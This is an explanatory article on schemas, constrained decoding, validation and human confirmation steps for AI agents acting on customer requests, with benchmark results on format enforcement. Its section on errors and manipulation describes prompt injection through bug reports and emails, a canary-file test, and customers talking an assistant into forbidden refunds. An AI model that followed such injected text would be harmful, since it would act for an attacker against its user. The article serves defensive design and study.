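# Schemas and confirmation steps for free-text input to AI systems

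## From free text to action: what schemas and confirmations check

Schemas and confirmation steps are two controls on AI systems that act on free text, or natural-language input with no fixed structure, such as a customer's request, an email or a product review. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output may contain, their types and their permitted values. A confirmation step requires a person to accept an interpretation or a planned action before it takes effect. Developers use these controls with language models, the programs that read and write text in chat assistants and customer-service systems, because a model can misread a request and because other people can write text that steers it. Ordinary security advice includes both. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, for instance, recommends requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as running scripts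 or sending email to outsiders, and validating a model's output instead of executing it automatically.

### One message and four places to check it

On the morning of Wednesday 7 October 2026, a customer of an imaginary travel company types, "Cancel my Tuesday booking and refund the card." The account holds two flights. Booking B-417 leaves on Tuesday 13 October and cost $180. Booking B-392 leaves on Friday 16 October and cost $240, but the customer bought it the previous evening, also a Tuesday. The account also holds a credit card and a gift card. The customer means the flight that leaves on Tuesday and wants the money back on the credit card that paid for it.

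A database cannot look up "the Tuesday one", so a model first has to work out that the customer wants to cancel a reservation and get a refund, that "Tuesday" identifies the reservation, and that "the card" identifies where the money goes. The model then writes this interpretation into typed fields: action `cancel`, booking `B-417`, refund to `credit_card`, amount `180.00`. Ordinary software uses these fields to change the company's records. When a model interprets the message and fills the fields in a single pass, as models often do, the fields are the first place anyone can inspect its interpretation.

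Interpreting a message depends partly on facts outside it. Without the current date and the list of bookings, the system can't tell what "Tuesday" refers to. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which announces a feature that forces model output to fit a developer's schema, contains a similar request, for orders placed "in may of last year". In that example, the developer's instructions supply the current date.

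Constrained decoding is the first control to act, because it works while the model is writing. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema. If the refund field permits only `credit_card` and `gift_card`, the model cannot write "the usual one" there. Engineers call the result structured output.

Once the fields exist, ordinary software can validate them by checking that their values satisfy stated rules: that B-417 exists, that it belongs to this customer, and that the customer paid $180. Google's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of this feature for Gemini models, tells developers to validate values in their own application even though the output is already syntactically correct. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with little supervision, suggests comparing a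 proposed action with authoritative data on price, policy, identity and inventory. A price that the model quoted two messages earlier is not authoritative, so comparing the refund amount with it would not confirm what the customer paid.

The system can then show the customer a read-back, which is a restatement of what it understood. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) reproduces one from an airline conversation, in which the assistant restates the reservation number, the full refund and the original payment method, and asks the customer to reply "yes". A useful read-back of the booking message would likewise contain the resolved values, as in "B-417, leaving Tuesday 13 October, $180 to your credit card". "I'll cancel your Tuesday booking and refund the card" would be close to useless, because it repeats the customer's own ambiguous words, and the customer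 will agree with them whichever booking number is in the field.

The last control is approval, in which a customer or company employee sees what is about to happen and decides whether to allow it. A single screen often serves as both read-back and approval, as in the airline conversation, but the two differ when the action has an effect that the message never mentioned. If the company keeps a $60 cancellation fee, for example, a read-back can restate the request perfectly and leave the fee out, while an approval screen has to include it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* places the decisive checkpoint before a purchase, cancellation, refund or irreversible change, and says it should show the exact order, the final price, the travellers or items affected and any restrictions. Just asking "shall I proceed?" may leave out too much. The checkpoint comes before the action because an airline that has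 cancelled a reservation cannot simply restore it and may have to compensate the customer instead.

### Well-formed, correct and authorised

An output is well-formed if it fits the schema, correct if it matches what the person meant, and authorised if the person allows it. The booking message can produce outputs with several combinations of these properties.

| Output for "Cancel my Tuesday booking and refund the card" | Well-formed | Correct | Authorised |
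|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel B-417, $180 to the credit card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel B-392, $240 to the gift card | Yes | No | No |
| Cancel B-417, refund to the credit card, minus a $60 fee the customer has not seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancel B-392, $240 to the credit card, for a customer who lets the assistant cancel any booking | Yes | No | Yes |

The output that cancels B-392 and credits the gift card has the right type and a permitted value in every field, but it would cancel the wrong flight. The booking exists, belongs to the customer and was bought on a Tuesday, and a gift card is a kind of card. When OpenAI launched its structured-output feature, it warned that the model could still make mistakes within the values, and Google asks developers to handle "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

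Software can check whether an output is well-formed using only the schema. Whether the output is correct depends on what the customer meant, which no company record contains. Validation can still catch some misreadings. For example, a programmer could require the departure day to match the weekday in the message, and the software would then reject B-392. But that rule would treat "Tuesday booking" as a Tuesday departure for every customer, including one who wants to cancel last night's purchase. If a read-back names the flight, the customer can confirm or correct it in a few seconds.

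A schema can lead a model to supply something the customer never said. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for customer-service agents, includes rules for a fictional airline that require the agent to obtain a reason for each cancellation: a change of plan, a cancellation by the airline, or other reasons. The booking message gives no reason. If the schema makes the field mandatory and offers only those values, a model that completes the form has to pick one, and its choice will look exactly like an answer from the customer. The developer can avoid this by permitting an empty value, as OpenAI did in an example that extracts tasks from meeting notes, where the owner and due date may be null if the notes do not specify them. The assistant can then see that the reason is missing and ask for it.

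Authorisation is permission, which can come with conditions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe it as a policy that the user issues with the task, covering the resources, transformations and recipients the user allows and the outcomes the user prohibits. An action must also comply with the company's own rules, even if the customer agrees to it. At the fictional airline of Barres and colleagues, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it changes the booking database. It may cancel a booking only if the customer bought the ticket within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. The cancellation software does not check any of this, so the agent must make sure the rules are met before calling it.

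Suppose the customer bought B-417 in August, in economy and without insurance. Under those rules, the airline would not permit its cancellation, even though that is the cancellation the customer wants and would confirm. It would permit the cancellation of B-392, which was booked less than a day ago. Validation that correctly enforced the rules would therefore block the cancellation the customer meant and allow the wrong one, because the rules cover only what the airline permits.

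### Errors and manipulation

The examples so far involve honest users. If the system cancels B-392, it has misread a message written in good faith. Manipulation is different because someone writes the text to steer the system. Developers can study common errors and fix them one at a time, and customers won't look for new ones to exploit, but an attacker whose wording fails can try another.

The best-known form of manipulation is prompt injection, in which text from a third party makes a model depart from the task it was given. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) explains how it arises. A program joins the developer's instructions and the material to work on into one string, so whoever wrote the material can include instructions too. The paper gives the example of an agent asked to fix a reported software bug. The researchers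 add a request to the end of the bug report to create a harmless, unrelated file called `pipipi.py`. If the file appears in the agent's finished work, the agent has followed an instruction from the bug report's writer.

The booking message comes from the customer, so a third party needs another way to reach the model. If the assistant searches the customer's inbox for the flight confirmation, anyone who has emailed the customer could get text in front of the model. The customer may not notice injected text even when reading the same emails. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a security organisation's list of risks for language-model applications, an injection can work even when people cannot see it, as long as the model processes the content.

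OWASP also defines the term more broadly, so that it includes a user's own prompt if that prompt changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways. An example is a customer who talks the assistant into a refund that the company's rules forbid. A read-back doesn't protect against this, because the person asked to confirm the refund is the one manipulating the assistant. The company has to rely on validation or on an employee's approval.

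An email falsely claiming that B-392 leaves on Tuesday contains no instruction, and a model misled by it is still carrying out the task of cancelling the Tuesday booking. Jacob and colleagues therefore leave such deception outside their definition, and they acknowledge that restricting the data types an agent receives does not prevent it. A false booking number fits its field as well as a true one. Checking the departure date against the airline's records would expose this lie, but a false claim about something no database records would be harder to catch.

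### Leaks, and how studies count them

A control fails when it lets a wrong or hostile interpretation through. Constrained decoding will always let B-392 through, since it is a valid booking number. Validation will miss the error if the software checks only ownership. A read-back will miss it if the wording is vague or if the customer says yes without reading, which becomes more likely as the number of prompts grows, an effect researchers call approval fatigue. Adding another control helps if it relies on different information. A read-back that repeats the model's summary and a validator that checks the fields against that same summary will tend to miss the same errors.

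Researchers need to know how often controls let through what they should block and how much useful work they prevent. Task success is the share of tasks that the system completes properly. Jacob and colleagues call it utility and measure it without an attack. To decide whether a task was completed properly, Barres and colleagues can check the database at the end of the conversation, the information the agent gave the user, or the actions it took, depending on the task. For the booking message, a database check would require that B-417 is cancelled, $180 is refunded to the credit card and B-392 is unchanged. An assistant that told the customer the refund was on its way but never issued it would fail this check.

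Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The researchers choose the goal and the attempts to count, so rates from different tests are not directly comparable. Jacob and colleagues use a different rule in each of their own three tests:

- For a shopping agent, they start from the products that the agent reliably selects when nobody attacks it, and count the cases in which it visits the product's page under attack but selects something else.
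- For an agent that arranges meetings, they count the email threads in which a phrase standing for private calendar details appears in an email from the agent.
- For the bug-fixing agent, they count the runs in which the unrelated file appears in the submitted changes.

Only the shopping rule leaves out tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

Attack success rates also depend on where in the process a study counts successes. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system executes an effect that violates the user's policy. If an injected email led the assistant to propose refunding a stranger's card and the customer rejected the proposal on the approval screen, they would count the attack as a failure. A study that scored the model's proposals would count it as a success. Both counts would be accurate, because the first measures the whole system and the second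 measures the model inside it.

Human reviewers at the approval screen are usually measured by the unsafe approval rate, the share of rule-breaking proposals they approve. A reviewer shown ten rule-breaking cancellations and ten legitimate ones could refuse all twenty and get the best possible score, zero, even though no customer could cancel anything. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report the legitimate approval rate, the share of benign proposals that reviewers approve. Overall accuracy would show the problem less clearly, because a reviewer who refuses all twenty and one who approves all twenty would both score 50%.

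Refusing legitimate requests matters more outside the laboratory, where most requests are honest. Suppose the travel company receives 1,000 cancellation requests, of which five are hostile, and a new approval screen leads its staff to refuse one legitimate request in ten. The company turns away about 100 honest customers to stop at most five bad cancellations. That isn't worthwhile for refunds of $180, but it might be if each hostile request could empty a customer's account.

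## How a schema is enforced while the model writes

A developer who wants the booking request as typed fields can describe the format in the prompt, can check the model's answer and ask again if it fails, or can block every token that would break the format. Most systems write the fields in JSON, a text notation that puts named values inside braces, as in `{"action": "cancel", "booking": "B-417"}`. They specify which fields are permitted in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the structure of JSON data.

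### Asking, and asking again

Asking the model to follow a schema takes the least work, but the results vary widely. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) cites earlier research in which models produced correct JSON from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. When OpenAI launched its structured-output feature, it reported that in its own evaluation an older model, gpt-4-0613, matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time, while a new model using the feature matched them every time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking tokens, because OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand complex schemas better.

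A model can get an answer wrong in trivial ways, such as putting a friendly sentence before the opening brace, leaving out a field or writing a price as words. In parse-and-retry, software parses the answer, checks it against the schema and resends the request if either step fails, often with the error message attached. OpenAI's documentation still suggests validation and retries for its older JSON mode, which produces valid JSON but doesn't enforce particular fields.

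If attempts were independent and each fit the schema with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three attempts would then leave one request in 1,000 without a usable answer if *p* is 90%, and more than one in five if *p* is 40%. Real attempts are not independent, because whatever caused the first failure is still in the prompt. A model set to always choose the most likely token will normally repeat its mistake exactly unless the software changes the prompt. Each retry also requires generating another full answer.

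### From schema to legal tokens

In constrained decoding, the software that applies the constraint, called the engine, compiles the schema into a grammar before the model writes anything. The grammar is a set of rules defining every text that fits the schema. For the booking schema, the rules require an opening brace, the field name `action`, a colon, one of the permitted actions, and so on to the closing brace. The engine keeps track of the grammar state, which is its current position in these rules.

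Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop that follows:

1. The engine updates the grammar state to match the text so far.
2. From that state, it works out which tokens in the model's vocabulary could legally come next. The result is a mask, with a 1 for each legal token and a 0 for each illegal one.
3. The model reads the prompt and the text so far, and gives every token a score, which the software can turn into a probability.
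4. The engine applies the mask, which removes the illegal tokens. The probabilities of the legal tokens are then renormalised, or scaled up until they add up to 1.
5. The software picks a token and adds it to the text. The loop repeats until it picks the marker that ends the output, which becomes legal only when the object is complete.

Suppose the text has reached `"refund_to": "` and the schema allows `credit_card` and `gift_card`. The allowed tokens are those that begin either value, such as `credit` or `gift`. Once the model has written `credit`, only one ending remains, so the engine can fill in `_card` without running the model.

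This shortcut can make constrained output faster than ordinary output. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Guidance, an engine that uses it, took a median of 6 to 10 milliseconds per token, against 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints. Another engine, Outlines, took 30 to 47 milliseconds per token and needed several seconds to compile each schema first.

The mask checks only the next token, so it can lead the model to a wrong answer. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the correct answer is 89000 but the model is inclined to write "89,000". The engine blocks the comma, and the model, forced off the output it favored, adds too many zeros and produces 890000, which is a valid integer but ten times too large. Separate experiments examine how often formats damage answers.

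A mask can't ensure that the model makes progress on its answer either. OpenAI warns that in JSON mode, a model that hasn't been told to write JSON may produce spaces until it reaches the length limit. Each space is valid because JSON permits spaces between its elements.

### When the model's preferred answer is illegal

Suppose the travel company has a field for what an unhappy customer wants, and its schema allows only `refund` or `exchange`. A customer writes that two employees have promised different things and that she now wants to speak to a manager. If, for simplicity, each possible answer is a single token, the engine divides each allowed token's probability by the total for the allowed tokens, here 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, to get its new probability.

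| Answer | Model's probability | Legal | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 |
| `exchange` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25 |
| `escalate` | 0.60 | No | 0 |

The model's most likely answer is lost. The company's software receives `refund` three times in four, or every time if the engine always picks the most likely token. The field looks the same as it would if the model had given `refund` a probability of 0.99. Logging the masked probability doesn't help much, because 0.75 looks like reasonable confidence. The useful warning sign is the 0.40 total, which shows that most of the model's probability lay outside the schema. An engine would have to record that total before rescaling.

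Parse-and-retry would give the same odds in this example, because discarding every `escalate` and trying again leaves refunds and exchanges at three to one. It would need two and a half attempts on average. But the rejected answers would be in the logs, where a developer might notice that customers keep asking for something the schema doesn't offer.

As with the missing cancellation reason, the schema should allow a value for uncertainty, such as `unclear` or null, JSON's empty value. The developer also has to tell the model that the option exists and when to use it. The model can then move the 0.60 from `escalate` to `unclear`, which leaves the mask nothing to remove. If the developer adds `unclear` to the values the mask allows without telling the model, the model might give it 0.02 and leave 0.58 on `escalate`. Masking then raises `refund` to 0.30 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.71, and the model rarely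 picks `unclear`.

Providers therefore show the model the format as well as enforcing it. Anthropic's documentation says its service automatically adds a prompt describing the expected output, and Google lets developers attach a description to each field to guide the model. A suitable description here would be "Use `unclear` if the customer asks for neither a refund nor an exchange." A schema from an untrusted party can be abused, so developers should treat it with the same caution as any other outside text.

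OpenAI's feature requires every field in the schema to appear in the output, so the standard way to leave a field empty is to set it to null. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values when the input is unrelated to the schema, since it may otherwise invent values. Google's sample schema for spam similarly includes `other` alongside phishing, scams and unsolicited promotion.

A default value is a poor substitute. According to its documentation, Bedrock, the model-hosting service from Amazon Web Services, accepts JSON Schema's `default` keyword but doesn't enforce it, so the default is only a hint and the model may write something else. Software at the company using the model can also undo the repair if it treats an empty field as a refund instead of asking the customer or passing the case to an employee.

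### How often engines enforce the whole schema

Agarwal and colleagues describe constrained decoding as guaranteeing 100% adherence by construction, which is true only if the engine has correctly turned every rule in the schema into its grammar. JSONSchemaBench, which Geng and colleagues released in January 2025, measures how often engines do this.

The benchmark contains 9,558 real-world schemas in ten sets. Nearly 5,800 come from public code on GitHub, and the researchers sorted these into sets by size, from fewer than 10 fields to more than 500. The other sets include descriptions of functions that a model can call, settings for Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) and formats from the Washington Post. The researchers left the smallest and largest GitHub schemas out of their experiments because they considered them too easy and too hard, so the results cover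 eight sets.

The researchers tested four open-source engines (Guidance, Llamacpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the closed services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. The open-source engines all ran Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, which the researchers also ran without any engine for comparison. Each schema got one attempt, with 40 seconds to compile and another 40 to write the answer.

Geng and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "supports this schema":

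- **Declared coverage** counts the schemas that an engine processes without rejecting them or crashing.
- **Empirical coverage** counts the schemas for which the output in the experiment actually fits.
- **True coverage** counts the schemas for which the engine's constraints are exactly equivalent to the schema, so that it permits every output that fits and blocks every output that doesn't.

The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. If an engine accepts 80 schemas out of 100 and produces fitting output for 60 of those, its compliance rate is 75%. Developers can use this rate to estimate how far they can rely on the engine's acceptance of a schema.

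True coverage is the ideal measure, but testing can't establish it because the number of possible outputs is infinite. Empirical coverage is a substitute that tends to overstate how well an engine enforces a schema, because even an engine that enforces nothing gets credit when the model follows the schema by itself, as the small Llama model did for 90% of the function descriptions.

The table shows results for those function descriptions and the hardest GitHub set tested, whose schemas have 100 to 500 fields. Each cell lists declared coverage, empirical coverage and compliance rate, in that order.

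| Engine | Function descriptions | GitHub, 100 to 500 fields |
|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Guidance | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.60 / 0.41 / 0.69 |
| Llamacpp | 0.98 / 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.39 / 0.63 |
| Outlines | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.47 / 0.03 / 0.06 |
| XGrammar | 1.00 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.28 / 0.41 |
| OpenAI | 0.89 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.09 / 1.00 |
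| Gemini | 0.86 / 0.86 / 1.00 | Under 1% support |

Every engine handles simple function calls well, so the choice hardly matters for them. OpenAI's service rejected nine in ten large schemas, but the ones it accepted all worked. XGrammar accepted more than two thirds of the large schemas and produced output that fit the schema for fewer than half of those. Outlines scored badly mainly because it timed out. Some common features, such as limits on the length of a list, took it between 40 seconds and 10 minutes. That would be too slow for a live customer conversation, but timing out is much safer than silently accepting a bad value.

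A second experiment separates these failures more clearly. The maintainers of JSON Schema publish a test suite that pairs each schema with examples that fit it and examples that don't. Geng and colleagues tested the four open-source engines on 43 categories from this suite. An engine passed a test case only if it allowed every matching example and blocked every non-matching one. Guidance passed every test case in 13 categories, Llamacpp and XGrammar in one each, and Outlines in none.

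An engine is over-constrained if it blocks outputs that the schema permits, and under-constrained if it allows outputs that the schema forbids. XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 categories and failed to compile schemas in only three. Guidance had compile failures in 25 categories and was under-constrained in one. For a system that issues refunds, a compile failure is better than under-constraint, because the developer finds out before any customer does. An under-constrained engine accepts the schema but doesn't enforce some of its rules, so the model may break them.

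Guidance produced the most output that fit the schema on six of the eight sets, but the benchmark is not entirely neutral because it was published through the same GitHub account that hosts Guidance. It also tested software from late 2024 and a model that is tiny by present standards, so the 13% for unconstrained output on large schemas does not show how well the best current models would do.

### What the major providers promise in 2026

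The closed services have expanded their schema support since those tests. OpenAI supported only part of JSON Schema when it launched the feature in 2024, as the programmer Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs*. It has since added number ranges and text patterns, both of which were missing from its late-2024 documentation, according to the benchmark. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for number ranges, null values and alternative structures. Anthropic released its feature as a public beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

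All three still support only a subset of the language, and the subsets differ:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Text patterns | Yes | Simple patterns | Not listed |
| Length of a list | Minimum and maximum | Minimum of 0 or 1 only | Minimum and maximum |
| Fields the model may omit | None, but null can stand in | Up to 24 per request | Yes |
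| Limits on complexity | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | 180 seconds to compile, among others | May reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

OpenAI and Anthropic return an error when a schema uses an unsupported feature, a cautious approach that gave the closed services their high compliance rates in the benchmark. For convenience, most functions in Anthropic's code libraries avoid the error by removing the unsupported rule. If a developer sets a minimum of 100 for a number, these functions send the model a plain integer field and mention the minimum in the field's description. Many of them then check the answer against the original rule. At least one, a TypeScript function for plain JSON schemas, removes the rule without checking the answer, so the minimum in the developer's code is not enforced.

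The guarantee has exceptions even for a fully supported schema. A model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal then replaces the fields. OpenAI returns it in a separate `refusal` field. Anthropic marks it in the stop reason but still returns the usual HTTP success code, so a program that checks only that code would try to read the refusal as a cancellation order.

An answer can also hit the length limit and stop partway, even though the schema allowed every token. The result might be `{"action": "cancel", "booking": "B-4`. Software that closes the quotation mark and the brace would then treat the fragment `B-4` as the full booking number. Both companies tell developers to check for incomplete answers, and Anthropic recommends retrying with a higher limit. Programs that read fields as they arrive, which OpenAI allows, need particular care because they could start cancelling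 before the rest of the order arrives, if it arrives at all.

Anthropic also says its service doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values in a fixed list, so a schema that permits `Gift card` may produce `Gift Card` with no error. The refund software would then find no match if it looks for an exact one. Anthropic advises ignoring capitalisation when comparing such values.

### What validation still has to check

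The engines do not support some JSON Schema rules. For example, the `if` keyword could require a gift-card number whenever the refund goes to a gift card. Geng and colleagues checked the documentation of the six engines they studied and found that none supported `if` or `uniqueItems`, which forbids repeats in a list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not include `if` in their lists of supported features in 2026 either. Developers can often use `anyOf` instead, which offers the model one complete structure for credit cards and another for gift cards that requires the number. This works for a few cases, but each additional condition multiplies the number of structures.

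Other rules across fields can't be written in standard JSON Schema at all. It has no keyword for comparing the values of two fields, so it can't require a return flight to leave after the outbound one, or a refund and a cancellation fee to add up to the ticket price. Ordinary code can check either rule in one line after the model finishes writing.

A developer can put some facts from a database into the schema. The travel company could look up the customer's bookings first and then build a schema that permits only `B-417` and `B-392`. The model could no longer invent a booking number or name another customer's flight, and an attacker's text would have less influence on the output. This would be slower, since each new list needs a new grammar, and it may also reduce privacy. Anthropic stores compiled schemas separately from messages, for up to 24 hours after their last use, and tells developers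 never to put protected health information in them.

The list may also lack the right option. If the customer means a flight booked through another account, the model has to choose one of two wrong bookings unless the schema allows null. The list can also become outdated if the customer cancels B-392 on the website after the lookup, so the company's software still has to check the booking again when it carries out the order.

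Ranges have a similar weakness because they can't catch a wrong amount that falls within the limits. Where the provider supports it, a schema can limit refunds to between $0 and $5,000, which stops a misplaced decimal point from turning $180 into $18,000. The range still allows $1,800, which is a plausible price for another ticket. Validation can compare the amount with what this customer paid for this booking, which a fixed schema doesn't contain.

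When one of these checks fails, it is easy to send the error back to the model and retry, which is sensible for a missing field or a misspelt value but risky for a value whose meaning is in doubt. If the model is told that the return date must be later than the departure date, it can satisfy the rule by changing either date, and the new answer will pass validation even if the customer never mentioned that day. If the customer's message doesn't make clear which date is wrong, the software should ask.

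## Whether a required format makes answers worse

A valid order can contain the wrong booking, and the required format may cause some of these errors. A model may solve a problem less well when it has to answer in JSON than when it can answer in ordinary prose. Researchers have argued about this since 2024. Most now agree that some models lose accuracy, but they disagree about whether the cause is the request for a format or the masking of tokens that enforces it. The cause matters to developers because a better decoding engine can recover only the accuracy lost to masking.

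### The 2024 claim and the replies

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues compared three levels of restriction: switching on JSON mode, asking for a format in the prompt, and letting the model answer freely before converting its answer in a second step. For most models, the two-step method scored nearly the same as unrestricted prose. They concluded that strict formats may hinder tasks that need reasoning but can improve classification. On DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly better in JSON mode, perhaps because it had fewer possible answers to choose from.

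The same year, dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, published a response. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites it as arguing that the drop came from unfair comparisons between constrained and unconstrained settings.

Other researchers accepted that there was a loss and tried to repair the decoder, whose mask checks only one token at a time. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin an answer in two ways, but 90% of what it would write after the first beginning breaks the required format, and nothing after the second does. With token-by-token masking, the model still picks each beginning half the time. Discarding invalid answers only after they were complete would favour the second beginning by ten to one. Grammar-aligned decoding tries to approximate those odds, which are closer to what the model would have written by itself.

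### Separating the request from the mask

This repair would achieve little if most of the damage happened before masking began. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested that possibility in *The Format Tax* by running the same prompts with masking on and off. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Their maths formats had a field for reasoning followed by a field for the answer, so the models could show their working, but only inside the format.

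The researchers scored answers leniently, so a correct answer in broken JSON still counted. If software couldn't parse an output, it searched the text for an answer, and for maths another model judged whether the answer was right.

Six of the models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. On the maths, science and logic tasks, these models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they could answer in any format. When the prompt asked for a specific format, accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to 57.3%, and only 55.7% of outputs were valid. Enforcing the format raised validity to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by just under two more points, to 55.7%.

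Models may lose accuracy when they fill in fields because they write out less of their reasoning. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the free answers to the same questions. Answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when their length changed most, whether they got shorter or longer. This is only a correlation, and it was equally strong with and without masking.

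Masking can do more harm than these averages suggest. The six open-weight models lost an average of 6.6 points on maths answers in JSON when the prompt only requested the format, and 11.0 when the engine also enforced it. gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 88.9% of the maths problems in free text. It lost 2.7 points when asked for XML and 59.4 when forced to write it, because it then filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It lost nothing when forced to write JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had optimised the model's training for JSON.

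Two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly better on average with a format than without one, so requiring a format doesn't always make answers worse. All ten models are smaller or older than the strongest current ones, which may not do worse with a format either.

### Small models and hidden errors

Some developers use much smaller models so that an assistant can run on the user's device. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems, including arithmetic and true-or-false logic. The table compares asking for JSON with enforcing a schema.

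| Share of outputs | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, even in malformed output | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in usable output | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Software that can use only valid output gets about as many right answers with or without an enforced format. Enforcement makes the failures harder to spot, though, because every output passes the format check and nearly nine in ten are wrong. Without enforcement, more than a third of the outputs fail the check, and the software can then retry or ask a person.

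The enforced schema had no field for working, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. A model that is only asked for JSON can still do its calculation outside the object. That would fit the arithmetic results, in which 32.2% of answers were right when JSON was only requested, but 3.3% were both right and in a usable form.

Ray also ran a cleaner test, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether or not the engine enforced the schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. All 104 incorrect entries under enforcement had the wrong duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo produced an entry for 180 minutes, with everything else correct. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1 for the duration, so the calendar would have accepted the entry. Ray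 doesn't explain why masking affected this field. A read-back that included the duration would have let the user catch the error.

Enforcing a schema can raise or lower a small model's accuracy. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate because it wrote such poor JSON without enforcement, though its accuracy also depended on which engine applied the schema. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model nearly twice as large, fell from 39.0% to 23.7% with enforcement.

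### Why two studies blame different causes

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on testing and running language models, Verma (2026) blames the decoder for worse answers. Verma gave three open-weight models 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss from enforcement |
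|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Two of the three models did better when asked for JSON, but all three did worse when the decoder enforced it. Verma treats the gpt-oss figure as noisy, so the evidence against enforcement comes mostly from Llama.

Nguyen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and offer a proof that masking can't lower accuracy if everything else stays the same. They hold the prompt and the model's working fixed and look only at the final answer. Masking divides each legal token's probability by *Z*, the legal tokens' total. If the right answer is legal and has *n* tokens, then:

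P(right answer, masked) = P(right answer, unmasked) ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

No *Z* is greater than 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. For example, if a two-token answer has a probability of 0.54, and legal tokens account for 0.8 of the probability at the first step and all of it at the second, masking raises the answer's probability to 0.54 ÷ 0.8, or 0.675.

The proof takes the working as given, so it doesn't cover a format that shortens or disrupts the working. Its definition also treats an answer as right only if it appears in the required form. In the hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, masking turned "89,000" into 890000. Any reader would say the mask had ruined a correct answer, but under the proof's definition it did no harm, because the comma had already made the first answer wrong.

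Nguyen and colleagues apply the same strict rule in their experiments. The two studies share a test and one model, and each includes an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Verma |
|---|---|---|
| Models answering | Ten open models, 1.7 to 27 billion parameters | Three open models, 8 to 20 billion parameters |
| Tasks | GSM8K, joining the last letters of names, competition maths | GSM8K |
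| JSON schema | `reason`, then `answer` | Not shown with the results |
| Working inside the JSON | Yes | Unknown |
| Right answer in unparseable output | Counts as wrong | Rule not stated with the results |
| Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, requested → enforced | 56.7% → 90.9% | 95.1% → 93.9% |
| Llama 8B on GSM8K, requested → enforced | 42.1% → 71.8% (Llama 3) | 80.5% → 55.2% (Llama 3.1) |

Strict scoring explains most of the gains that Nguyen and colleagues report. When they only asked Llama for JSON, 58.7% of its outputs could be parsed. If 42.1% of all outputs were right, then about 72% of the parseable ones were. When they enforced the format, nearly every output could be parsed and 71.8% were right. Enforcement made more answers parseable but probably didn't improve the arithmetic. The same is probably true of Gemma2-9B, whose score rose from 0% to 86.7%.

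Some of the rejected outputs contained valid JSON inside code-formatting marks. In others, the model worked through the problem in prose and put the JSON at the end. Nguyen and colleagues count both as failures because the prompt asked for JSON alone.

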